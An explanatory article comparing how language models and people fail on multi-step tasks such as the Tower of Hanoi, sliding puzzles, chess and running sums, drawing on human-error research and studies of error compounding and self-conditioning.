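# How language-model reasoning failures differ from human failures on multi-step tasks

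## What counts as a reasoning failure in people and in models

A multi-step task requires a chain of steps, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. Examples range from long division to a mathematical proof or a week's delivery schedule. Reasoning roughly means working through such a chain. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), describes it as reaching a sound conclusion by linking intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. A reasoning failure on a multi-step task is a chain that breaks the rules at some step, stops before the goal, or ends in a wrong answer.

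People often make mistakes on multi-step tasks, and institutions plan for them. Hospital staff count the instruments used in an operation to make sure none is left inside the patient, and casinos rotate their dealers because dealers who do one task for too long start to make errors. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) uses these examples to argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fail differently and need different safeguards. Researchers have described many kinds of model failure, which *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts along two axes, but testing that argument on multi-step tasks requires only a few terms.

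### How a model gets from question to answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. To continue a text, it computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, cites sampling as the reason ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question.

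A setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token. According to teaching material from the University of New Mexico, the model divides each score $z_i$ by the temperature $T$, and the probability of token $i$ is then $e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$. Suppose a model is solving a puzzle and choosing between two tokens, "C" with a score of 2 and "B" with a score of 1. It writes "C" about 73% of the time at temperature 1, more than 99% at 0.2, and about 67% at 1.4. At temperature 0 it always takes the token with the highest score, although Thinking Machines note that commercial services are not fully repeatable even then. If "B" is the wrong move, a model that usually gets this step right will still sometimes write "B", and it then computes every later token from text that includes the error.

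A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. This intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The programmer Armin Ronacher explains that a trace is ordinary text that the model writes to a scratchpad before the final answer. The model generates the trace token by token, with the same element of chance as in the answer.

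Two practical facts limit what an outsider can learn from a trace. First, the time a model takes depends partly on a setting that somebody chose. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes several levels of reasoning effort and recommends the higher ones only where tests show a benefit worth the extra delay and cost. Second, the trace may be hidden. OpenAI says in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to its downloadable models, that its hosted models will not offer the raw chain of thought "for the time being".

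### How a person does the same work

A person has to keep track of the task in working memory, which is small. Its contents fade after about 15 to 20 seconds unless the person rehearses them, according to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. Psychologists first estimated its capacity at seven chunks, plus or minus two, and later at four, plus or minus one. A chunk is whatever the person remembers as a single item, such as a familiar word or a well-learned pair of words. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that when experimenters prevent silent rehearsal, people recall about three chunks, however long the list. Pencil and paper help, and so does a puzzle whose pieces stay where the solver put them. A reasoning model's trace helps in a similar way, because earlier steps remain in the text the model reads.

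People also monitor and adjust their reasoning as they work. *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* (Richardson and Ball, 2024) describes this as two processes that run alongside the reasoning. Monitoring tracks a shifting feeling of certainty about how well the reasoning is going. Control acts on that feeling, so a person who feels confident carries on, while a person whose confidence drops may change strategy, ask for help or give up. People tend to answer easy items quickly and confidently, and hard items more slowly and with less confidence.

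People are far from perfect at monitoring their own reasoning. Ball and Richardson (2025), in *Metareasoning*, discuss experiments with trick problems, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once. People who gave the wrong answer were about as confident as people who had correctly answered ordinary general-knowledge questions. But they were less confident than people who had solved the trick problem, so their confidence gave some indication of whether they were right.

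### Slips and mistakes

The most useful distinction among human errors, drawn by the psychologist James Reason, is whether the plan or its execution was at fault. His 1990 definition of error, reproduced in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course, covers every occasion when a "planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to achieve its intended outcome", unless chance intervened.

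A slip is a correct plan carried out wrongly, while a mistake is a wrong plan or rule carried out as intended. (Everyday English uses "mistake" for both, as Schneier and Sanders do in their title. Here it has the narrow sense only when contrasted with "slip".) James Reason gives medical examples in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems has made a mistake, and so has a junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose because they don't know that kidney disease requires it. Reason groups lapses, which are failures of memory such as a nurse giving a dose late, with slips.

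The two kinds of error need different remedies. Rechecking the prescription may well catch a misplaced decimal point, but it won't catch a wrong formula if the checker also believes that formula is correct.

Applying Reason's scheme to language models takes some care because it depends on intention, and it is not obvious that a model has any. A workable substitute is to compare the plan in the model's trace with the moves in its answer. An error has the form of a slip if the answer departs from a correct plan in the trace, and the form of a mistake if it follows a wrong rule set out there. This method requires a visible trace and assumes that the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. Reason's exception for chance also needs adjusting because it was meant for outside events. Sampling a token is part of how the model works, so a wrong move caused by an unlucky draw still counts as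 the model's error.

### Three discs and four attempts

The Tower of Hanoi illustrates these terms. The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C, and a stack of discs on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild the stack on peg C, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so three discs take 7. Disc 1 is the smallest, and "1C" means "move disc 1 to peg C".

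| Attempt | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest solution | 1C, 2B, 1B, 3C, 1A, 2C, 1C | Solved in 7 moves |
| Detour | 1B, 1C, 2B, 1B, 3C, 1A, 2C, 1C | Solved in 8 moves, one more than necessary |
| Wrong peg | 1B, 2C, 1C, 3B, 1A, 2B, 1B | Every move legal, but the tower stands on peg B |
| Broken rule | 1C, 2C | Disc 2 lands on disc 1 at the second move |

The last attempt contains an illegal move, a step that the rules of the task forbid. The wrong-peg attempt is an unfinished solution, which breaks no rule but doesn't reach the goal before the moves run out. The detour is a success with one excess move, meaning one more than the minimum needed.

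Cheng and Ling (2026) use the same categories to score plans for a different puzzle in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*. Their verifier, a program that checks plans independently of the solver, replays each plan move by move and stops at the first illegal move without repairing it. Every plan falls into one of three groups: illegal, legal but short of the goal, or complete. A plan that reaches the goal but then continues past it does not count as complete. Cheng and Ling count excess moves only for complete plans, because a failed plan has no meaningful excess and recording its excess as zero "would reward failure".

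Errors in the same category can be slips or mistakes. A solver might put disc 2 on disc 1 after forgetting where disc 1 was, or after misreading the rule about sizes. The wrong-peg attempt looks more like a mistake. With two or four discs, the right first move takes the smallest disc to the spare peg. With three discs, that opening, followed through consistently, builds the tower on the wrong peg. In *Prospective memory and executive functions in adults across the wider autistic spectrum*, participants practised with two discs before moving on to three. Someone could easily have carried the two-disc opening over to the three-disc task, which Reason would call misapplying a normally good rule.

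Suppose first that an observer watches a person solve a wooden version of the puzzle. *Game-Based Cognitive Health Training and Monitoring for Older Adults* (Demarchi, Puiatti and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual measures for a close relative, the Tower of London: excess moves, rule violations, time before the first move, time to completion and number of problems solved. Some of these are difficulty signals, meaning anything observable before the answer is checked that shows the solver is in trouble, such as delay, hesitation or low confidence. A long pause before the third move would be understandable, because that move takes disc 1 off the peg where it has to end up. *Left-handers look before they leap* notes that researchers link success on the puzzle to holding back moves that look right but are wrong. In the detour, the observer sees disc 1 go to the middle peg and then straight on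 to the target, which looks like a change of mind. In the broken-rule attempt, a larger disc visibly sits on a smaller one, and the person may well undo the move. Only the wrong-peg attempt could run smoothly to the end, and even then the observer can see that the finished tower is on the wrong peg.

Now suppose that a model returns its whole plan as a list. The observer sees only the entries in the middle column of the table, and all four lists look equally neat. "2C" looks no more suspicious than "2B", and the observer has to work out where disc 1 is at that moment to find out that "2C" is illegal. The detour can be spotted in the list, since disc 1 never moves twice in a row in a shortest solution. Anything like hesitation would show only in the delay before the answer or in the reasoning trace.

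But a person who wrote down all the moves in advance and handed over the sheet would show the observer just as little. Some of the apparent difference between people and models therefore comes from watching people work but reading only the models' finished answers. A fair comparison has to keep these two kinds of observation separate.

### The popular contrast as three claims

Schneier and Sanders put the popular view compactly. People, they write, tend to err at the edges of their knowledge. Human errors come in clusters, get more frequent with fatigue or distraction, and often go together with an admission of ignorance. Models are supposed to differ on each point that matters for catching errors. That gives three claims, which can be true or false independently of one another:

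1. **Model errors are scattered at random.** Schneier and Sanders write that they come "at seemingly random times". If so, knowing where a model failed yesterday is no help in predicting where it will fail today. The way to test this is to run the same problems many times and see whether the failures return to the same problems, the same steps or the same wrong answers. Sampling alone does not prove the claim. A model may fail one problem on nine runs out of ten and another on one run out of ten; chance decides each run, yet the failures are anything but evenly spread.

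2. **Model errors do not cluster by difficulty.** The essay itself speaks of "particular topics", and its example is a model that is as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. The step from topics to difficulty is explicit in a blog post from the United Nations University, which retells the essay and has model errors appearing across all subjects instead of around difficult ones. In a multi-step task, one rough measure of difficulty is the length of the shortest solution: 7 moves for three discs, 15 for four, 1,023 for ten. There is a catch, though. Even if every step carried the same small risk, longer tasks would fail more often, simply because they offer more chances to go wrong. The error rate per step therefore matters as well as the share of tasks that fail.

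3. **Model errors come with undiminished confidence.** On this view a model is "just as confident when saying something completely wrong" as when it is right. Testing it means comparing confidence on right and wrong answers, by calibration (how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right) and by sensitivity (how well confidence separates the right answers from the wrong ones).

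The part of each claim about people also needs testing. According to the United Nations University post, people hesitate or express doubt where a model does not, but the trick problems above show that people can be confidently wrong. Reason supports the human part of the first claim. He holds that human errors take recurrent and predictable forms, and he lists the belief that they strike "out of the blue" among the myths of his field.

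Schneier and Sanders also qualify their view, allowing that some of the strangeness of models is "more human-like than it first appears". They point out that a small change of wording can change the answers to an opinion poll as well as those of a chatbot. Their essay dates from January 2025, when reasoning models were still new. It relies on examples rather than measured error rates for people and models on the same tasks, so its three claims are best read as hypotheses.

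## Broken rules, unfinished plans and needless moves

According to the popular contrast, a person who is struggling takes a roundabout route, whereas a model breaks a rule or presents a wrong answer as if it were finished. Puzzles solved move by move are a good test of this claim because a program can replay every solution and sort the failures. The claim fits the models of 2025 fairly well, but it fits the strongest models of late 2026 much less well, at least on sliding puzzles. It also understates how often people break rules.

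### One score in three parts

Cheng and Ling combine the three ways of falling short into one number, which they call success-weighted plan efficiency:

$$\mathrm{SPE} = R \times Q \times E$$

$R$ is the share of all plans in which every move is legal. $Q$ is the share of those legal plans that reach the goal. $E$ is the average economy of the legal plans that reach the goal, where economy is the minimum number of moves divided by the number used. The eight-move detour on the three-disc Tower of Hanoi has an economy of 7/8, or 0.875.

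Suppose a model returns 10 plans. Nine are legal, six of the nine reach the goal, and those six have a mean economy of 0.8. Then $R$ is 0.9, $Q$ is 6/9, and SPE = 0.9 × 6/9 × 0.8 = 0.48. Scoring every failed plan as zero and averaging over all 10 gives the same result, (6 × 0.8)/10 = 0.48. The two methods agree whenever at least one plan succeeds, because the denominators cancel. The formula therefore does not assume that the three kinds of failure are independent.

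The factors are more informative than the product, because another model could also score 0.48 by finishing all 10 puzzles legally with about twice as many moves as necessary. A program that checks only for illegal moves would catch one of the first model's four failures and would miss the second model's extra moves.

However, $R$ counts whole plans, so a sixty-move plan with one bad move counts the same as one in which every move is bad.

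### Seven models on sliding puzzles

The puzzle in Cheng and Ling's October 2026 study is a 4-by-4 grid of numbered tiles with one blank cell. Each move slides a neighbouring tile into the blank, and the goal is to put the tiles in order. Some boards have up to three blocked cells. A move is illegal if it takes the blank off the board or into a blocked cell.

Seven models each tried 400 boards three times, for a total of 8,400 plans. The main set was 320 boards whose shortest solutions take 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves. The other 80 boards need 50 or 60. Each attempt had to be a complete plan in a single response, without tools or feedback, and the instructions asked for the shortest possible plan.

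To find the minimum number of moves for each board, Cheng and Ling added up how far each tile had to travel. A move shifts one tile by one cell, so it can reduce that total by at most one, and no solution can have fewer moves than the total. They kept only boards that had a solution of exactly that length, so the minimum is certain. These boards are unusual because a solver can reach the goal without ever moving a tile further from its place, while many sliding puzzles require such moves.

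| Model | Legal plans ($R$) | Legal plans reaching the goal ($Q$) | Economy ($E$) | Mean excess moves | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 0.830 | 8.3 | 0.830 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 0.807 | 9.7 | 0.807 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.745 | 13.0 | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 85.0% | 0.558 | 28.4 | 0.466 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 85.7% | 0.541 | 30.5 | 0.456 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.2% | 63.0% | 0.629 | 19.1 | 0.377 |
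| Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 58.0% | 0.615 | 19.8 | 0.344 |

*Results on the 320 main boards (960 plans per model). Economy and excess moves cover completed plans only.*

Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 broke no rules and finished every puzzle, including the 80 longest, but they often used more moves than necessary. On the main boards, 27% of Astra's plans were as short as possible, compared with 24% of Fable 5's and 10% of Opus 5.5's. The waste grew as boards required more moves. Astra's economy fell from 0.82 on boards needing 30 moves to 0.63 on boards needing 40. On the longest boards, Astra averaged about 126 moves where 55 would have been enough.

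On this task, the remaining error in frontier models is making needless moves, which is usually thought typical of people. These moves count as failures because the instructions asked for the shortest plan.

The four weaker models failed 1,116 times on the main boards. In 112 of these failures, the plan contained an illegal move. In the other 1,004, about nine in ten, every move was legal but the tiles ended up in the wrong arrangement. Legal plans missed the goal much more often on boards that needed more moves. Haiku 4.5's legal plans reached the goal 80% of the time on the shortest boards and 32% of the time on those needing 40 moves.

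In the table, Luna and Haiku 4.5 have better economy than Sol and Sonnet 5.5, although they finish far fewer puzzles. Judging the four models only by their successful solutions would therefore rank them in the wrong order. Part of the reason for the better economy is that Luna and Haiku 4.5 succeeded more often on the short boards, where there is less room for waste, but they were also more economical at each board length.

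A year earlier, broken rules accounted for a much larger share of failures. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 50 random boards of the 8-puzzle, the 3-by-3 version. The best, GPT-5-Thinking, solved 30% on the first attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle in one of three prompting conditions and none in the other two, and its most common failure was an illegal move. The models often presented sequences containing illegal moves as solutions. GPT-5-mini was a partial exception, because under two of the prompts it frequently declined to answer or asked for clarification.

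Schepanowski and Ling then allowed up to three further attempts, each starting from the last valid position. In one version, they also told the model how many moves the shortest solution had. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68%. Its successful solutions averaged 49 moves against a minimum of 21, so it too made many needless moves once it could get past its illegal ones.

In a last experiment, Cheng and Ling removed the need to know the rules by giving the model a list of legal moves, from which it chose one at a time. No model solved a single puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run. The scoring matters in interpreting this result, because a repeated position counted as a failure, and the model saw only the current board and its own previous move. A person who moves a tile back and forth for a while and then solves the puzzle has made excess moves, but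 a model that did the same would have failed under these rules.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about broken rules and unfinished plans began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. They drew 25 answers per model at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves, and began to fail at around eight, which take 255.

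Near the point of collapse, the reasoning traces became shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. The first wrong move could also come earlier on a larger puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues did not grade Tower of Hanoi solutions for length, so the later dispute was not about needless moves.

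*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was solving the seven-disc puzzle, which takes at least 127 moves. At move 23 it put disc 5 on top of disc 3, and at move 63 its output stated that all the discs were on peg C. The length alone showed that the solution was wrong, since 63 moves is the minimum for six discs.

According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), the first reply came from defenders led by Lawsen, who argued that the models cut their answers short because the full answers would exceed the output limit. If a move takes ten tokens to write, the solution for 13 discs needs about 82,000 tokens and cannot fit within the 64,000-token limit, while the solution for eight discs needs about 2,600. The limit could therefore explain failures on the largest puzzles, but hardly those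 at eight discs, even with a long reasoning trace.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, then started a new request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight discs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also provides evidence against the objection, since none of the outputs was cut off when models had to write out the whole solution in one pass.

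When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and had trouble from four discs on. In most runs, they failed in a different way, making no illegal moves but going back and forth without finishing.

The objection to River Crossing, another of the Apple puzzles, was stronger. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without certain combinations ever being left together. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues counted these cases as failures. Given only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where few routes work. The unsolvable cases do not explain every failure, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also failed with three pairs, a solvable case that takes 11 moves.

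A later reply, *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), tested execution by giving models an explicit rule for the ten-disc puzzle. At move $n$, the model writes $n$ in binary and moves the disc that matches the position of the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third disc moves. The experimenters also shuffled the disc labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as before, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate.

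Both sides thus agree that supplying the algorithm does not prevent the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models cannot reliably follow logical steps. *A model of errors in transformers* takes it as evidence that reasoning was not the problem, since the prompt left nothing to work out. In Reason's terms, the errors look like slips, because the models were given a correct plan but made a wrong move in carrying it out. The execution account seems better for the Tower of Hanoi. It also makes the early error with 12 discs less puzzling, because random errors will sometimes come early in a long task.

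How later models handle this puzzle is only partly known. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi and eight other puzzles. Gemini can hold about a million tokens of text and GPT-5 Pro about 400,000, so lack of space is a much weaker explanation for failure, yet the paper still describes a "sharp collapse" once a solution exceeds the model's ability to keep track of the position.

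The sliding-puzzle results from October 2026 show that the strongest models can now write long legal plans that reach the goal. On the longest boards, their plans averaged between 126 moves (Astra) and 154 (Opus 5.5). But that is about the length of a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi solution, and the 2025 collapse began at eight discs. Cheng and Ling did not test the Tower of Hanoi, so their results do not settle whether the collapse has disappeared or now begins at a higher number of discs.

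### Illegal moves in chess

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for a single move in each of 1,500 positions. Because the model makes only one move per position, accumulated error cannot explain an illegal one. A third of the positions were familiar openings that appear in at least 1,000 master games. Another third came from playing ten random moves per side from the start. For the rest, they scattered pieces over the board at random, producing legal positions unlike any in normal play.

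The rules of chess are the same in all three groups of positions, but the models did not apply them equally well. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the familiar positions, 8.2% of the randomly played ones and 51.6% of the scattered ones. With extended thinking off, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. The last figure includes answers that hit a length limit, and is about 54% without them. GPT-5 did far better at moderate reasoning effort than at minimal effort. At moderate effort, it made no illegal moves in the randomly played positions but made them in more than 10% of the scattered ones.

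Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models fail to apply the rules systematically outside familiar positions. Data in their appendix suggest a narrower failure for the reasoning model. In 54% of the scattered positions, the player to move is in check, so the king is under attack and the next move has to deal with it. Checks are rare in the familiar positions. GPT-5 at moderate effort made illegal moves in 21.9% of the scattered positions with a check and in 0.9% of those without one, so nearly all of its remaining illegal moves broke this one rule. The problem was broader for the models with little or no reasoning. Even when neither side was in check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 33% in randomly played positions to 52% in scattered ones.

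In a 2023 experiment by Reingold and Sheridan, cited by Pleiss and colleagues, expert and novice chess players had to spot double checks, in which two pieces attack the king at once. The pieces appeared either as the usual symbols or as unfamiliar letters. The letters slowed the players down, but error rates stayed below 1% for both groups in both notations. This is a clear example of the human half of the popular contrast between people and models, in which difficulty makes people slower but not less accurate.

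The two tasks are not matched, however. Reingold and Sheridan changed how the pieces looked, while Pleiss and colleagues changed where the pieces stood. The human players only had to recognise an attack, in what Pleiss and colleagues call a simplified setting. The models had to read a whole board from a line of text, choose a good move and write it in the correct notation. Nobody has tested people on the 1,500 positions given to the models, though it is quite possible that they would rarely play an illegal move on a scattered board. The overlap in subject is suggestive, since GPT-5 went wrong by overlooking checks.

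Full games show the same split between breaking the rules and playing badly. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play against an opponent that moved at random. The models could ask for the board and a list of legal moves at any time. Models without reasoning training lost 72% of their games by failing to return a valid action, and only 3% by checkmate. For reasoning models, the figures were 24% and zero. The random opponent rarely outplayed the models, unsurprisingly, but many of them could not follow the procedure for a whole game.

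Legal moves varied widely in quality. Kolasani and colleagues count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, blundered on 31% of its moves, while o4-mini at medium effort blundered on 4%.

Comparisons with human players rely on ratings, which are hard to interpret. The strongest model that Kolasani and colleagues rated, o3 at low effort, was rated 758 on a scale tied to chess.com, slightly above the average player there. In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), no model beat Maia-1100, a chess program built to play like a human amateur. Maia-1100's rating is about 1600, which Liu and colleagues describe as roughly average for people on another site. Ratings also measure how often a player wins, not how it loses. Several models in *ChessArena* chose illegal moves more than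 5% of the time even when the prompt listed the legal ones. An average club player seems very unlikely to do that, but neither rating would show this difference.

### How people do on towers and tiles

Psychologists have used tower puzzles for decades to test planning, so there is good evidence on how healthy adults go wrong. In *Normative Data for the D-KEFS Tower Test in Greek Adult Population*, Tsatali, Eleftheriadou and colleagues (2025) tested 249 adults aged 20 to 85. The test has the same rules as the Tower of Hanoi, with nine problems that use up to five discs. The hardest problem takes 26 moves.

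On the tower test, people made on average between 1.4 and 1.7 times as many moves as necessary, depending on their age group. For the models that finished every sliding puzzle, the same ratio on Cheng and Ling's main boards works out to 1.33 for Astra, 1.39 for Fable 5 and 1.52 for Opus 5.5. These figures are close to the human ones, though the puzzles differ and the human ratio also includes towers that people failed to complete. The models' ratio rises to between 2.3 and 2.8 on the longest sliding puzzles, but the tower test has no problems of that length.

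People also broke the rules. Greek participants in their twenties averaged 0.4 violations over the nine problems, or about one every 23 problems, and those in their sixties averaged 1.7, or about one every five. The figures for older people may be somewhat high, because everyone over 50 in the sample had come to a clinic with worries about their memory, though the clinic found no impairment. In the older American norms, people aged 12 to 59 typically committed no violations. On the sliding puzzles, the four weaker models broke a rule in 2% to 5% of their plans, and the three strongest never did.

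These numbers show that people break rules as well as making needless moves. They aren't enough to conclude that people break rules more often than models, partly because the scoring differs. The tower test keeps counting violations after the point where Cheng and Ling's verifier would have stopped.

Some tests hide human rule-breaking by blocking illegal moves. In *Assessing Planning Ability Across the Adult Life Span*, Unterrainer, Rahm and colleagues (2019) gave 7,703 German adults a computer version of the Tower of London, in which balls move between rods of different heights. The program refused illegal moves and recorded the attempts. Participants were shown the minimum number of moves for each problem, between four and six, and scored a point only if they solved it in that number. Most people solved nearly all the four-move problems. A highly educated man of 45 who solved half of the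 24 problems in the minimum number of moves would have ranked at only the 12th percentile of his group. Many people therefore find the best solution to very short problems most of the time, but like the models, they start to take detours as the problems get longer.

People also make needless moves because they don't plan far ahead. With the pieces in front of them, they can try a move and see what happens with almost no effort, so they tend to plan only a little way ahead. When each move takes more effort to enter, they plan further and make fewer needless moves. The models in Cheng and Ling's study had no board to experiment on, so their needless moves came from plans they had written out in full.

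The closest human counterpart to the sliding-puzzle study is Pizlo and Li's *Solving combinatorial problems* (2005), which gave people the 15-puzzle (the same 4-by-4 puzzle without blocked cells) and versions of other sizes. Participants solved the 15-puzzle reliably, building up a solution systematically without much searching. They reached the goal about as reliably as Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, and far more reliably than the four weaker models. The study doesn't show how the best models' excess moves compare with people's on the same boards.

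Nobody appears to have tested people and the models of late 2026 on the same sliding puzzles, towers or chess positions, and Pleiss and colleagues list a human test on randomised boards as future work. The comparison would be fairly easy for sliding puzzles, because Cheng and Ling have 400 boards with known minimum solutions. People could try them twice, once by moving tiles and once by writing down the whole plan before moving any. Writing the plan first is the fair match for a model's single response, and there is little evidence on how often people would break a rule or stop before reaching the solution under that condition.

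## How errors build up over many steps

One bad move spoils a plan, so a solver with a low error rate per step can still fail most long tasks. The popular view that people notice their errors and go back, while a model's errors accumulate, is largely right for small models and for models that answer without reasoning first. It is much less accurate for reasoning models, and people miss a large share of their own errors.

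### The compounding formula

Suppose a solver gets every step right with the same probability $p$, whatever happened before, and never repairs an error. The chance of getting through $t$ steps is then $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the length of task that the solver completes with probability $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

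Even odds of success mean $s = 0.5$. With $p = 0.99$, the task length is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. With $p = 0.999$, it is about 693 steps.

| Error rate per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 4 |
| 1% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Cutting a model's error rate per step to a tenth lets it complete tasks about ten times as long. On a test of single steps, a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible, which is why Sinha and colleagues think short tests understate progress.

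The same arithmetic applies to people. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) puts the human error rate at 1% to 5% for simple but nontrivial actions, such as writing a line of code. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people building spreadsheets on their own got 3.9% of cells wrong. At that rate, the chance of at least one error is about 50% after 17 formulas that feed into one another and 98% after 100. This agrees fairly well with field data, in which inspectors who spent several days on each of 85 working spreadsheets found errors in 94% of them.

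People tend to underestimate how quickly errors build up. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) reports that many people, when told that 5% of formulas are wrong, put the chance of an error somewhere in the spreadsheet at 15% or 20%. With only ten formulas, the chance is already about 40%.

Human error rates can be much lower for simple actions that a procedure prescribes. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) uses one error in 1,000 as the standard rate for carrying out an action in a nuclear control room.

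### Errors that breed errors

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the task supplied both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), models could fail only in execution.

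The main models came from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and answered without reasoning first. All but the smallest got the first step right nearly every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per step to produce that result, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first step.

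Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, checking only whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, so an earlier error didn't count again. Accuracy still fell as the turns went on.

The two likely causes of the drop in accuracy were the growing length of the text and the build-up of the model's own errors in it. To separate them, the experimenters rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. This second effect is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when the text it is reading contains its own earlier errors.

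Increasing model size fixed only the first problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they too got worse as the rate of injected errors rose. A plausible explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

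When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained these models to get answers right rather than to continue the text plausibly. They also point out that the models' earlier reasoning was no longer in the text, so each turn started fresh. The second explanation has some support, because models without reasoning also improved when they could see only the last few turns.

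Telling the models to recheck their totals worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first, then ran out of room for the extra text. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

A running sum is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also examined labelled failures of agents, which are models that act step by step in an environment such as a website. They judged that roughly 20% to 48% of these failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. In one, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. This is weaker evidence than the results from injected errors, since an agent can also repeat itself because it hasn't found a better approach.

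People don't have a constant error rate either. Sinha and colleagues contrast the models' decline with people's tendency to improve with practice, but that improvement soon levels off. Panko reports little further reduction in errors after about six months of experience, and novices typically make only about twice as many errors as experienced workers. Working conditions can matter more than experience. According to a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants, which Panko draws on, moderately high stress doubles an experienced worker's error rate on tasks with set steps. On tasks that require diagnosis and decisions, it multiplies the rate by five, or by ten for a novice. The handbook also gives a doubled rate under very low stress, which is consistent with the casinos' worry about dealers who do one task for too long. Software inspectors also find fewer errors when an inspection runs long.

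There is even a human counterpart to self-conditioning, though the evidence for it is thin. Nuclear engineers have assumed for four decades that failing one action makes failure at the next more likely. Yang and Park write the assumption as

$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first failed}) = \frac{a + (100 - a)k}{100}$$

where $k$ is the chance of failing the second action with no influence from the first, and $a$ is the degree of dependence in percent. With $k = 0.001$, even the handbook's "low" dependence of 5% raises the chance of a second failure to about 5.1%, some fifty times the original.

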